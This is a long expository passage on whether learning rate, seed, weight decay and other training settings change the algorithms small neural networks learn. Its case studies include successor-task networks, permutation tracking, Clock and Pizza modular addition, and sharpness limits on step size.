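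In another of their experiments, the seed decided which rule a network followed. The task was to turn English statements into questions, and every training question fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or the main clause's auxiliary verb. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the second, which is correct, gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Of 80 six-layer networks with the same settings and training data, most scored 100% on sentences of this kind and some scored 0%, which requires using the wrong rule consistently.

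So the seed can produce the kind of difference that Zhang and colleagues attributed to the learning rate. The learning rate may still have an effect, but it would probably be a change in how often each outcome occurs, which is hard to estimate from a few runs.

### What three runs can show

Suppose a researcher trains three networks at a high rate and three at a low rate, and finds some feature in all three high-rate networks and in none of the others. If the rate made no difference, any three of the six networks would be equally likely to be the ones with the feature. There are

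6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

ways to choose three from six, and only one of them matches the result. The one-sided exact test therefore gives a probability of 1 in 20. If the researcher would have been just as interested in the opposite result, it is 1 in 10. No other result with three runs per rate is stronger evidence than this one. If one low-rate network also has the feature, the one-sided probability rises to 1 in 5. With five runs per rate, a perfect split has a probability of 1 in 252.

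The calculation assumes the researcher chose the feature before looking at the networks. Someone who looks through several attention heads and picks the one that differs has had several chances to find a coincidence. The recursion head was a surprise finding, so confirming it requires a new set of runs.

A researcher can also miss a real effect by using too few runs. If a network has a 90% chance of generalising at the high rate and a 50% chance at the low rate, and each rate gets three runs, there is only a 9% chance that all three high-rate runs will generalise and all three low-rate runs will fail. To detect this difference four times out of five, with the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher needs about 25 runs at each rate.

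The successor study measured accuracy with only three seeds per setting, but the recursion head's gradual fading over a series of learning rates is further evidence that the rate has an effect. A steady trend over several rates is harder to explain by luck than a difference between two. If five networks trained at five different rates had heads of random strength, there would be only a 1 in 120 chance that the strengths followed the order of the rates.

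### Less training or different training

A network with a low learning rate changes less at each update, so after the same number of updates it may simply have learned less. Take the single weight with loss w² again, starting at 1. A rate of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.8 at every update, and a rate of 0.01 multiplies it by 0.98. After 20 updates the weights are 0.012 and 0.67. This gap reflects a difference in training progress, because the slow run also reaches 0.012 after about 221 updates and is then in the same state as the fast run after 20.

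The usual control is to compare the networks at equal training loss, regardless of how many updates each needed. This removes the difference between them when there is only one weight, but it may not when there are more. An example is the loss 10x² + y², with both weights starting at 1.

| Learning rate | Updates | x | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 5 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.19 |

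The losses are almost the same, but most of the slow run's remaining loss comes from y and most of the fast run's comes from x. The learning rate has changed the path the weights take as well as how fast they move along it. In this example the difference is temporary, since both runs end with both weights at zero. A comparison at equal loss therefore also needs to check whether the difference remains when both runs continue training.

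Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, compared image classifiers at equal training loss. They studied how an update based on one image affects the loss on another. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the two images, a small step of size ε on the first changes the loss on the second by approximately

−ε g₁ · g₂.

When the product is positive, learning from one image also helps with the other, and Fort and colleagues call the network stiff between them. Stiffness falls as two images of the same class become less alike. The researchers measured the distance between images at which stiffness reaches zero, using five constant learning rates. At the same training loss, networks trained at higher rates had a shorter distance, so each update helped with a smaller range of similar images. The researchers concluded that the learning rate affects the function a network learns, as well as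 how fast it trains.

This is good evidence that progress does not explain every effect of the learning rate. But stiffness depends on a network's weights as well as on the function it computes. In many networks, multiplying all the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves every output unchanged but changes the gradients, which can change the stiffness. A difference in stiffness therefore does not prove that two networks would produce different outputs. The result also does not suggest that networks trained at high rates generalise better, because Fort and colleagues associate high stiffness with good generalisation, and the high-rate networks were stiff over shorter distances. Fort and colleagues did not test inputs longer than those in training or identify the algorithms the networks learned.

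Training progress remains a serious possible explanation for the successor networks' results. Their near-perfect training accuracy does not rule it out, because accuracy on short inputs can stop improving long before accuracy on long ones does. In Zhou and colleagues' addition experiments, networks were almost perfect at the training lengths early on, but the best design's accuracy on 90-digit sums kept rising for much of the remaining training. With some other position codes, accuracy on long sums jumped without any change at the training lengths.

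The schedule also put the small-rate successor networks further behind than the tenfold difference in rate would alone. After warm-up, the rate at update s was proportional to C/√s, so the rates of the first T updates add up to roughly a constant times C√T. A network with C = 0.1 therefore needs about 100 times as many updates as one with C = 1 to reach the same total. This total is only a rough measure of progress, but it is reason to think that even training ten times as long might not be enough.

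### Settings that change with the rate

Changing the learning rate can change other parts of training, even if the researcher leaves every other setting alone. Weight decay is a clear example. It pulls all weights towards zero, and many researchers, including Zhou and colleagues, apply it through AdamW, a variant of Adam. In common software, AdamW first multiplies each weight by

1 − learning rate × weight decay

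and then makes the update based on the gradient. With a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the factor is 0.9999. Over 10,000 updates, the shrinkage alone leaves 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of a weight. At a rate of 0.0001 it leaves about 90%. The gradient updates can restore what the decay removes, but they have much more to restore at the higher rate. If the high-rate network generalises better, stronger shrinkage could be the reason.

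A schedule that lowers the rate during training reduces the effect. If the rate follows a cosine curve from its peak down to zero, the average rate is half the peak, and the share left is about 61% for the higher rate and 95% for the lower one. For the counting task, Zhao and colleagues used a cosine schedule with a peak rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.1 and up to 10,000 updates, so the higher-rate case is close to a real experiment.

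A researcher cannot change the learning rate while holding everything about weight decay constant. If they lower the learning rate tenfold and raise the decay setting tenfold, the weights shrink by the same fraction per update, but the decay becomes ten times stronger relative to the gradient updates. If they leave the decay setting alone, that ratio stays the same but the shrinkage per update falls tenfold. The cleanest control is to repeat the comparison without weight decay. If the learning rate still has the same kind of effect, shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation.

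For addition, weight decay seems to matter less than the seed. Zhou and colleagues found that weight decays of 0.1 and 0.3 made good length generalisation slightly more likely, but some runs reached about 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums with a decay as low as 0.000001 or as high as 1. Zhao and colleagues used no weight decay for addition and still found two clusters.

Researchers also need to control batch size, which complicated the parity results of Anil and colleagues. A larger batch makes the updates less noisy, since a gradient averaged over four times as many examples has half the random error, while a higher learning rate increases the noise's effect on the weights. A researcher can separate the effects of batch size and learning rate by training with all four combinations of a high or low rate and a large or small batch. Large-batch runs process more examples in the same number of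 updates, so it helps to compare the runs at equal numbers of examples too.

The successor networks with C = 1 had a higher peak learning rate, a higher final rate and a larger total over training than those with C = 0.1, and each of these differences could matter separately. If C does influence the recursion head, the cause could be large steps early in training, when the weights are still close to random, or large steps later. One could test this by raising the rate only in the first part of training in some runs and only in the second part in others.

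### Effects that depend on the method

Researchers often compare training methods at one shared learning rate, assuming that this makes the comparison fair. Zhu (2026), in *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, tested this assumption for distillation, in which a small "student" language model (here 1.5 billion parameters) learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher" (7 billion). In dense training, the student learned from every token of its own answers, and in selective training, from only 5% of those tokens. The main selective method chose the tokens on which the two models' predictions differed most.

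On a test of school mathematics problems, dense training beat this selective method by 10.1 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 5.1 points at 0.00005. The models, data and number of updates were the same in both comparisons. Dense training gave similar results at all the rates tested, while the selective methods were more sensitive to the learning rate.

The learning rate could also determine whether one method looked better than another. Zhu compared two versions of the selective method, one that chose tokens using the current student and one that used the student as it was before training. At a learning rate of 0.0001, there was no clear difference between them. At 0.00005, the version with the current student was 3.0 points better, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.001).

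Zhu did not find that the learning rate reversed the ranking of the selection methods. With one seed, the ranking of methods at their best rates seemed to reverse, but this disappeared with three seeds. An early version of the results also overstated the difference between rates, because some runs were one-eighth as long as others. The advantage of dense training appeared to vary across rates by a factor of 5.2, but the factor fell to 2.0 when training lengths were equal.

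The learning rate made little measured difference on a second set of mathematics problems, where dense training led by 10.1 points at one rate and 10.9 at the other, though that test was too small to rule out a modest effect. The effect was much larger when Zhu trained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set. Dense training then led by 3.6 points at a rate of 0.000002, which could be chance, and by 34 points at 0.00001. These results come from a single-author preprint that used one pair of models and measured test scores rather than the algorithms the models learned.

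The successor experiment has a similar structure, with token order in place of the distillation method. It is tempting to conclude that the effect of the learning rate depends on token order because it was clear in natural order and not in reverse order. Zhu at first made an inference of this kind and withdrew it, because one result can be statistically significant and another not even when the two hardly differ. The correct quantity is the difference between the two effects:

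(high rate − low rate in natural order) − (high rate − low rate in reverse order).

This estimate combines the random error of four groups of runs instead of two, so it needs about twice as many runs per group for the same precision. With three to five seeds per group, Zhu estimated the equivalent quantity at 3.6 points with a standard error of 2.8, too uncertain to support a conclusion. With 12 seeds per group, the estimate was 3.8 points with a standard error of 1.7, just precise enough to exclude zero at the usual threshold.

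### An experiment that would isolate the effect

For the successor task, a good experiment would train networks at about five learning rates with the same architecture, data, padding and initialisation scale. It would use the same set of seeds at every rate, so each high-rate network has a low-rate partner with the same starting weights and data order. Before training, the researchers would decide how to measure the recursion head and which long numbers to test.

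| Other explanation | Control | What the successor study had |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | About 25 seeds at each rate | Three seeds per setting for accuracy, and attention maps at a series of rates |
| Training progress | Comparison at several equal training losses, then training until accuracy on long numbers stops changing | Near-perfect training accuracy at the small rate |
| Weight decay | A repeat without any | No value in the description of training |
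| Batch size | The same batch at all rates, then a second size | No value in the description of training |
| Schedule | Separate changes to the early and late rates | One constant that scaled the whole schedule |
| Token order and data | Every rate in both orders, with and without long carries in training | Both orders, with and without a depth limit |

The successor study was strongest on the last row and on its use of several learning rates. The most important gap is training progress, because a recursion head that develops gradually during training could look the same as one that depends on the learning rate.

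Changing the learning rate partway through training would address this directly. The researchers could take networks trained with C = 0.1, continue some at the same rate for much longer, and raise the rate for the others. If the head eventually develops in both groups, the small rate had only delayed it. If it develops only after the rate goes up, and does so in most seeds, the learning rate is a much better explanation than the seed or training progress. Lowering the rate in networks that already have the head would show whether they need large steps to keep it or only to acquire it.

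Combining five learning rates, 25 seeds and two token orders gives 250 runs, not counting repeats. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 networks for each model size in their counting task. Each run took up to two hours on a single graphics processor, and most of their networks were considerably larger than the successor networks.

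## When two networks count as running different algorithms

Even if a large enough experiment showed that the learning rate changes the recursion head, that would not prove that the rate changes the algorithm. A network without the head might do the same calculation with other components, or do it less accurately. Zhang and colleagues wrote of "different algorithms" without saying what makes two algorithms different, and several criteria are possible.

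Two networks could be said to run different algorithms if their outputs differ on some input. This is easy to test, but it can give the wrong answer in both directions. Two networks that follow the same procedure can still disagree if one of them follows it inaccurately. The running-bit and divide-and-conquer methods for parity, on the other hand, always give the same output even though they work differently. Another criterion is whether the networks compute different intermediate quantities, which does distinguish those two methods.

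A researcher can also compare how two networks respond to the same intervention. For the two token orders of the successor task, a wrong token in the output hardly affected one network but made the other start copying. Finally, a researcher can check whether the same heads or neurons perform each part of the computation in both networks. These criteria sometimes conflict, and work on other tasks suggests which to trust.

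### Two ways to track permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track objects as they change places. The input is a series of 100 moves, and after each move the model must output the current order of the objects. Three objects have six possible orders, and mathematicians call the corresponding set of moves S₃. The researchers also used five objects, which have 120 orders. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained language model.

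Suppose the objects start in the order ABC and there are four moves.

| Move | Effect | Order afterwards | Type of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | BAC | Odd |
| 2 | Bring the last to the front | CBA | Even |
| 3 | Swap the last two | CAB | Odd |
| 4 | Swap the first two | ACB | Odd |

Li and colleagues found that their networks each learned one of two methods. They found no sign of the obvious alternative, going through the moves one at a time, which would require about one layer per move in a transformer that has to answer immediately.

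The associative algorithm merges neighbouring moves. Moves 1 and 2 together reverse the order, and moves 3 and 4 together bring the last object to the front. Applying the two merged moves to ABC gives CBA and then ACB, the correct order. The network can merge moves 3 and 4 before computing where moves 1 and 2 put the objects, because the result doesn't depend on how the moves are grouped. Each layer doubles the number of moves a merged move covers, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. This is the divide-and-conquer method for parity, applied to permutations.

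The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the final order is odd or even. A swap is an odd move. Bringing the last of three objects to the front takes two swaps, so it is an even move. The example has three odd moves, so the final order is odd, which leaves only ACB, BAC and CBA. The network can count odd moves in a few early layers, and then uses an associative calculation to choose among these three orders.

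Li and colleagues plotted the vectors of such networks and found the six orders at the corners of a triangular prism. An order's parity determines which end of the prism it is at, and the remaining information determines which corner of the triangle. Each corner of the triangle therefore pairs an odd order with an even one, and the pairing varied between networks. In one pairing they describe, each corner corresponds to the place of C. If C is in the middle, the order is ACB if it is odd and BCA if it is even.

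Merging moves is harder in this form. After moves 1 and 2, C is in first place, so the network has to compute where moves 3 and 4 send the object in first place. On their own, moves 3 and 4 turn ABC into CAB. If the network has stored only that C ends up in front, it cannot distinguish CAB from CBA, so it cannot determine whether the object that started in first place ends up in the middle or last. It also needs the parity of moves 3 and 4. Li and colleagues did not work out how the networks carry out this merge, but they describe the mechanism as brittle and perhaps partly memorised.

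### Evidence from inside the permutation networks

In one group of networks, a linear probe could read the parity of the final order from the vectors of fairly early layers, well before a probe could read the order itself. In the other group, a probe could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. The two groups therefore differ in their intermediate quantities, but a network may contain a quantity without using it.

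Activation patching tests whether it does. The researchers ran a network on a clean series and on a corrupted series with a different first move. They then repeated the corrupted run, replacing the vectors at the first few positions of one layer with those from the clean run. To measure the effect, they compared how strongly the network preferred the clean answer to the corrupted one (the difference in log probability) in each run:

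restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means that it had no effect.

In the associative algorithm, the effect of move 1 reaches position 2 after one layer and position 4 after two, so restoring the first two positions after the first layer is enough to recover the answer ACB. In the parity-associative algorithm, the last position may already have received the parity of the corrupted series after the first layer. The patched network should then give an even order instead of ACB if the corruption replaced the swap in move 1 with an even move. If the replacement was another swap, the parity is still right and the patch should work as in the associative algorithm.

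The experiments matched these predictions. In some networks the two kinds of corruption gave the same pattern. In others, patching after the early layers produced answers with the wrong parity, but only when the corruption had changed the parity. For every network, the probes and the patching tests gave the same classification.

The groups also had different attention heads. Networks that computed parity early had heads that attended mainly to odd moves. In one such network for S₃, the clearest of these heads gave significantly more attention to odd moves than to even ones at 90% of the series lengths tested. In an associative network for the same task, the highest figure for any head was 3%.

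The networks therefore differ in their components, intermediate quantities and responses to intervention, and also in their outputs once the series is long enough. Both types were almost perfect up to about the training length, then accuracy fell steeply. In associative networks, accuracy on parity and on the full order fell at the same length, whereas parity-associative networks stayed accurate on parity at longer lengths, so a wrong answer could still have the right parity. The associative networks were generally more accurate on long series.

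For example, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 networks on gradually longer series of moves. After training on the first 25 moves, all five were perfect at that length. The two that learned the associative algorithm could already handle 50 moves, but the three that learned the parity-associative one could not. In their later experiments, Li and colleagues classified networks by their accuracy at different lengths instead of repeating the probes and patching. If they did the same here, the result is not fully independent of the classification, because both rest partly on the same measurements.

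This evidence makes a strong case for two algorithms. Li and colleagues point out that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm, so the real computations may be messier than the descriptions. But the two descriptions predict qualitatively different responses to patches.

### What decides which permutation algorithm a network learns

Architecture and initialisation had the largest influence on which algorithm a network learned, and model size had little. GPT-2 networks split roughly evenly between the algorithms, with or without pre-training. Pythia networks mostly learned the associative algorithm if they were pre-trained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed which algorithm a network learned.

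The researchers could also influence which algorithm a network learned. Networks that first learned to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This was true even of pre-trained Pythia networks, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. Networks trained from scratch on artificial documents in which certain permutations tended to appear together always learned the associative algorithm. Documents of random permutations had no such effect.

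Li and colleagues write that architecture, size, initialisation and training data fully determine which algorithm a network learns. This can be true only if the optimiser settings stay the same. They used only one learning rate, 0.00005. Their results establish that training conditions can affect which of two algorithms a network learns, but do not show whether the learning rate is one of those conditions.

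### Clocks and pizzas

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that small transformers learn this task in two different ways. Both start by placing each number on a circle. For modulus p and a whole number k, number a goes to the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p.

With p = 12 and k = 1, each number is 30° further round than the one before.

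The Clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

For 10 + 5, the angles are 300° and 150°, and the formulas give the point (0, 1), which is at 90°, the position of 3.

The Pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

average = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

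For 10 + 5, the average is (−0.18, −0.18). For 1 + 2, which has the same answer, it is (0.68, 0.68). Both points lie on the same line through the centre, at 225° and 45°, and doubling either angle gives 90°. A network can double the angle approximately with absolute values. If the average is (x, y), it computes

(|x| − |y|, (|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2),

which is (0, 0.26) for 10 + 5 and (0, 0.97) for 1 + 2. Both point to 3. Absolute values are easy for a feed-forward network, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, because |x| is the sum of the positive parts of x and −x. Zhong and colleagues first tested the doubling step by listing the network's outputs for all inputs, as *Modular addition without black-boxes*, a later study (2024), points out, though for one simpler network they also traced it through the weights.

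Each algorithm then gives every candidate answer c a score:

Clock score = cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c).

The right answer always scores 1 in the Clock algorithm, but in the Pizza algorithm its score depends on how far apart the two input numbers are.

| Sum modulo 12 | Average of the two points | Clock score of the right answer | Pizza score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
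| 1 + 2 = 3 | (0.68, 0.68) | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | (−0.18, −0.18) | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is at the centre and gives no information about the answer. A network can solve this problem by using several circles with different values of k, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In Zhong and colleagues' example Pizza network, which adds modulo 59, keeping only one circle reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while keeping three gave 91.4%. Their example Clock network still had 100% accuracy with three.

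Two main measures distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how the output scores respond to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. Pizza averages the two vectors, which treats them alike, so its value should be close to 100%. Clock multiplies them, which generally gives lower values. The measure was 99% for the example Pizza network and 33% for the example Clock network. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score still varies when the difference between the numbers is fixed, relative to its overall variation. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

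### Settings that move networks between Clock and Pizza

The Clock network has ordinary attention, while every position in the Pizza network attends equally to both inputs. Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions and varied the network's width. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share of it to do so. The architecture did not strictly determine the algorithm, since one very wide network with ordinary attention met the criteria for Pizza after several attempts.

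The learning rate was fixed at 0.001 in all the main experiments, but the stage of training mattered. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded.

Many networks fitted neither the Clock nor the Pizza description. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the statistics on Clock and Pizza mostly leave out the rest. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that some networks are hybrids, using some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. If so, a measure can change gradually across networks even though the two algorithms are separate.

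### The argument that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and concluded that Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm. Their argument starts from the input that a neuron in the first feed-forward layer receives, which is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

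The phases φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If they are equal, the expression becomes

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

All neurons with the same w then depend on only two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points. This sum is twice the average in the Pizza algorithm, and its values for all inputs fill a disc when plotted. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The inputs then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

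Networks with either kind of attention almost always produced the disc, including the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In those networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons. If the Clock network had already added the angles in its attention layer, as Zhong and colleagues' account requires, the points would have formed a circle. The torus appeared in an architecture that has no attention and receives the two numbers' vectors side by side.

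This is good evidence against a sharp division between the two attention types. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further by including the torus networks in the same algorithm. Adding coordinates turns the torus into the disc, and both kinds of network end with the answers arranged roughly on a circle. In their view, all four architectures carry out the same mapping from a torus to a circle, in different stages. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes a related argument. In both Clock and Pizza networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers. With p = 59 and k = 15, for example, a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to numbers about 4 away, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Combining the groups singles out one answer, which the study describes as an approximate version of the Chinese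 remainder theorem, a classical method for identifying a number from its remainders.

One objection to the broader claim is that the mapping from torus to circle is just modular addition written in coordinates, so any network that places its inputs and answers on circles and adds correctly must carry it out. Treating this shared mapping as a shared algorithm would also make running-bit and divide-and-conquer parity one algorithm, because both compute parity. The disc also merges some sums that the torus keeps separate. Modulo 12, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but both fall at the centre of the disc, while on the torus they are different points.

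Even the two attention types are not identical in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' data. They measured the distance between the types' distributions with a statistic that is zero when two distributions are the same. The distance was only 0.03 for the neurons' phases but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, although some individual networks of the two types were indistinguishable. They also found that a few first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond directly to a + b, so attention was doing a little of the multiplication in the Clock algorithm, though not enough to replace the later layers.

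The architectures being compared were trained with different learning rates, 0.00075 for ordinary attention and 0.00025 for constant attention, and with different weight decay. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of the same group varied both settings and found that the same formula always fitted the first-layer neurons best. So there is currently no evidence from modular addition that the learning rate switches a network between algorithms.

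For the two attention types, the data fit mostly the same algorithm with somewhat different use of attention better than two fully separate algorithms. The disc and torus networks differ more clearly, since they pass different information to the next stage. Whether they count as running different algorithms depends on how detailed a description has to be. "Adds modulo 59" is clearly too coarse, because it does not predict what happens when somebody changes an intermediate value.

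### One algorithm spread over more or fewer neurons

A description can also be too detailed. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. The researchers rescaled the gradients in the first hidden layer so that every neuron's gradient had the same size but kept its direction. For example, two neurons with gradients of size 1 and 3 would both get size 2.

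They measured how widely the computation was spread by the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective number of neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ².

If two of four neurons have size 1 and the other two have size 0, the effective number of neurons is 4/2 = 2. In a layer of 256 neurons, ordinary training gave an effective number of about 154 and 99.8% accuracy on new sums, while equal gradients gave about 254 and 97.6%.

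Sager and colleagues concluded that the algorithm had stayed the same. They fitted each network's output with a formula made up of terms like the Clock score, and it classified every held-out sum correctly. The tests for Pizza were negative. The formula is an incomplete description, since it explains only 57% of the variation in the ordinary network's scores and 42% in the other's. However, the outputs of networks trained in the two ways were about as similar as those of two ordinary networks with different seeds, so there is no sign that the unexplained variation comes from a second algorithm.

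Nevertheless, when the researchers repeatedly removed the most important remaining neuron, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the ordinary network and 61 in the other. The ordinary network also later learned subtraction more than twice as fast, largely because it could use neurons that had been nearly unused.

Different responses to removing a neuron do not show that these two networks run different algorithms, because each neuron contributes a larger share of the computation in one network than in the other. Removing a quantity that both networks use, such as a frequency k, gives a fairer comparison. Without the six strongest frequencies, accuracy was 19% in the ordinary network and 46% in the one with equal gradients. Removing six random frequencies did less damage, leaving accuracy at 62% in the ordinary network and 71% in the other. Both networks therefore depended on their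 strongest frequencies, the ordinary network more so.

Sager and colleagues also varied the ordinary learning rate together with weight decay. The effective share of neurons in use stayed between 53% and 63%, compared with 99% for equal gradients. On this task, the learning rate barely affected even how widely the computation was spread across neurons.

These cases suggest a working definition in which two networks run the same algorithm if one description of the quantities and steps in their computation predicts how both respond when a researcher changes those quantities. If they need different descriptions, they run different algorithms. Differences in components or accuracy are reasons to check whether the networks need different descriptions, but don't show that they do.

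### Is a successor network without a recursion head running another algorithm?

The table applies the criteria to the natural-order successor networks as well as the other cases.

| Difference in | Associative and parity-associative | Ordinary and constant attention | Ordinary and equal gradients | Successor at large and small rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes, on long series | Same answers, somewhat different scores | Small difference in accuracy | Yes, on long numbers |
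| Intermediate quantities | Yes, early parity | Mostly the same | None found | Unclear |
| Responses to interventions | Different in kind | Overlapping | Different in degree | Different in degree |
| Components | Parity heads in one type | Different use of attention | Different number of neurons | Recursion head missing at small rates |

The successor networks are more like the networks with ordinary and equal gradients than like the permutation networks. At small learning rates, they followed the reconstructed algorithm less reliably, but nobody has identified another procedure that they followed. The missing recursion head is weak evidence of another procedure, because several heads could jointly perform its function without any of them having a clear pattern. "The same algorithm, carried out less precisely" is therefore the better description for now, and it matches the wording Zhang and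 colleagues adopted in 2024.

That conclusion is tentative. The recursion head fades gradually as the learning rate falls, but we would also expect a gradual change if the networks were hybrids that relied more and more on a second method.

The most useful evidence would come from the trials in which small-rate networks depart from the reconstructed algorithm. Suppose that moving a position code has the predicted effect in 95 of 100 trials at the large rate and in 60 at the small rate. If the other 40 outputs are scattered around the predicted one, for example because the run of X0s starts one or two places too early or too late, the network is imprecise. If most of the 40 match the predictions of another procedure, across many seeds, the network is using that procedure at least some of the time.

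One candidate is a network that decides when to write X0 by looking at the token it has just written. For 23 (10111 in binary), the correct answer is 01 X1 X0 X0 X0. A researcher could change the first X0 to X1 right after the network writes it, then let the network continue. The reconstructed algorithm uses positions, so it would still fill the last two places with X0. A network that relied on its previous token would be more likely to get those places wrong.

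Activation patching could test whether small-rate networks use the same two positions as large-rate ones. The inputs 1011 and 1001 have answers of equal length, but the carry starts to change digits at different places. For 1011 and 101, the change starts at the same place, but the answers end at different places. A researcher could copy selected vectors from one input to the other within each pair, and try to move the start and end of the run of X0s separately. If this works at both learning rates but less reliably at the small one, the networks share an algorithm. If it works only at the large rate, and the small-rate networks still answer the unpatched inputs correctly, that would favour a second algorithm.

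Ablation would help interpret the missing head. The decoder has only four self-attention heads, so a researcher could remove every combination of them. If removing two heads from a small-rate network has the same effect on the run of X0s as removing the recursion head from a large-rate one, the two heads probably together perform the same function as the recursion head. If no combination has that effect, the small-rate network may be finding the start of the run in some other way, and cross-attention would be the next place to look.

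## How step size can favour one solution over another

Step size affected the finished successor networks, whether the small-rate ones used a second algorithm or a less precise version of the first. This is possible only because training can end in more than one place. A neural network has many settings of its weights that fit the training data about equally well, and the path that training takes can decide which of them it reaches. If the loss had a single minimum, as w² does for one weight w, every learning rate that converged would lead to the same result.

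Large steps may prevent training from settling at some minima. They may also change the order in which a network learns the patterns in its data, or alter its internal features more than small steps do. Each of these ideas is supported by proofs or measurements in some setting, but they are all still conjectures as explanations of length generalisation.

### Minima where large steps cannot settle

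Near a minimum, the loss in any one direction is approximately

loss = (h/2) × w²,

where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is h × w, so one update of gradient descent gives

new w = (1 − learning rate × h) × w.

The distance shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate has to be below 2/h. For the loss w², h is 2 and the limit is 1, which is why a rate of 0.9 converged in the earlier example and 1.1 did not. The same calculation for two sharper minima gives

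| Curvature | Limit on the rate | Each update at rate 0.01 | Each update at rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | Multiplies the distance by 0.9 | Multiplies it by 0 |
| 50 | 0.04 | Multiplies the distance by 0.5 | Multiplies it by −4 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, training can settle at either minimum. At 0.1, it reaches the flatter one in a single step but cannot stay at the sharper one. A weight that starts 0.001 away from the sharper minimum is 0.256 away after four updates. In a network with many weights, the largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate at which training can settle.

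This condition is proved, but it only rules out minima. A network with two weights, u and v, shows where training can settle instead. The network's output is u × v × x, and its one training example has input 1 and correct output 1, so the loss is (uv − 1)²/2. Every pair with uv = 1 fits the example perfectly, and the sharpness at such a pair is u² + v². If training starts at u = 5 and v = 0.22 with a learning rate of 0.01, the weights settle near 5 and 0.2, where the sharpness is about 25. At a rate of 0.1, only minima with a sharpness below 20 are stable. From the same start, the loss climbs from 0.005 to about 8.4 over eleven updates and then falls sharply, and the weights settle near 3.57 and 0.28, where the sharpness is about 12.8. *The Large Learning Rate Phase of Deep Learning* (Lewkowycz and colleagues, 2020) describes this behaviour and names it the catapult mechanism.

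In larger networks, the limit can matter throughout training. Cohen and colleagues reported in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that the sharpness tends to rise to about 2 divided by the learning rate, then stay near that value while the loss continues to fall unevenly. The sharpness would level off near 200 at a rate of 0.01 and near 20 at a rate of 0.1, so a higher rate keeps the weights in flatter regions from fairly early in training. This is an empirical finding about training that uses the whole data set for every update, which is rare for transformers.

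Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size, so stability depends on the curvature after this division. A direction with curvature 50 and a divisor of 5 behaves like one with curvature 10. Adam also averages gradients over recent updates. With the usual setting, which keeps 90% of the old average at each update, the limit on the rescaled curvature is 38 divided by the learning rate instead of 2 divided by it, as long as the divisors change slowly. A minimum can therefore be very sharp before rescaling and still be stable under Adam. Near a minimum, the gradients shrink and so do the divisors. This raises the rescaled curvature and can make the minimum unstable after training has seemed to settle there.

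### The best rates for image classifiers

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, studied how the initial learning rate affects where training ends. They trained image classifiers at a fixed rate, then either continued at a low rate or averaged the weights from several points in training. They also fixed the overall size of the weights, because the same learning rate has less effect as the weights grow.

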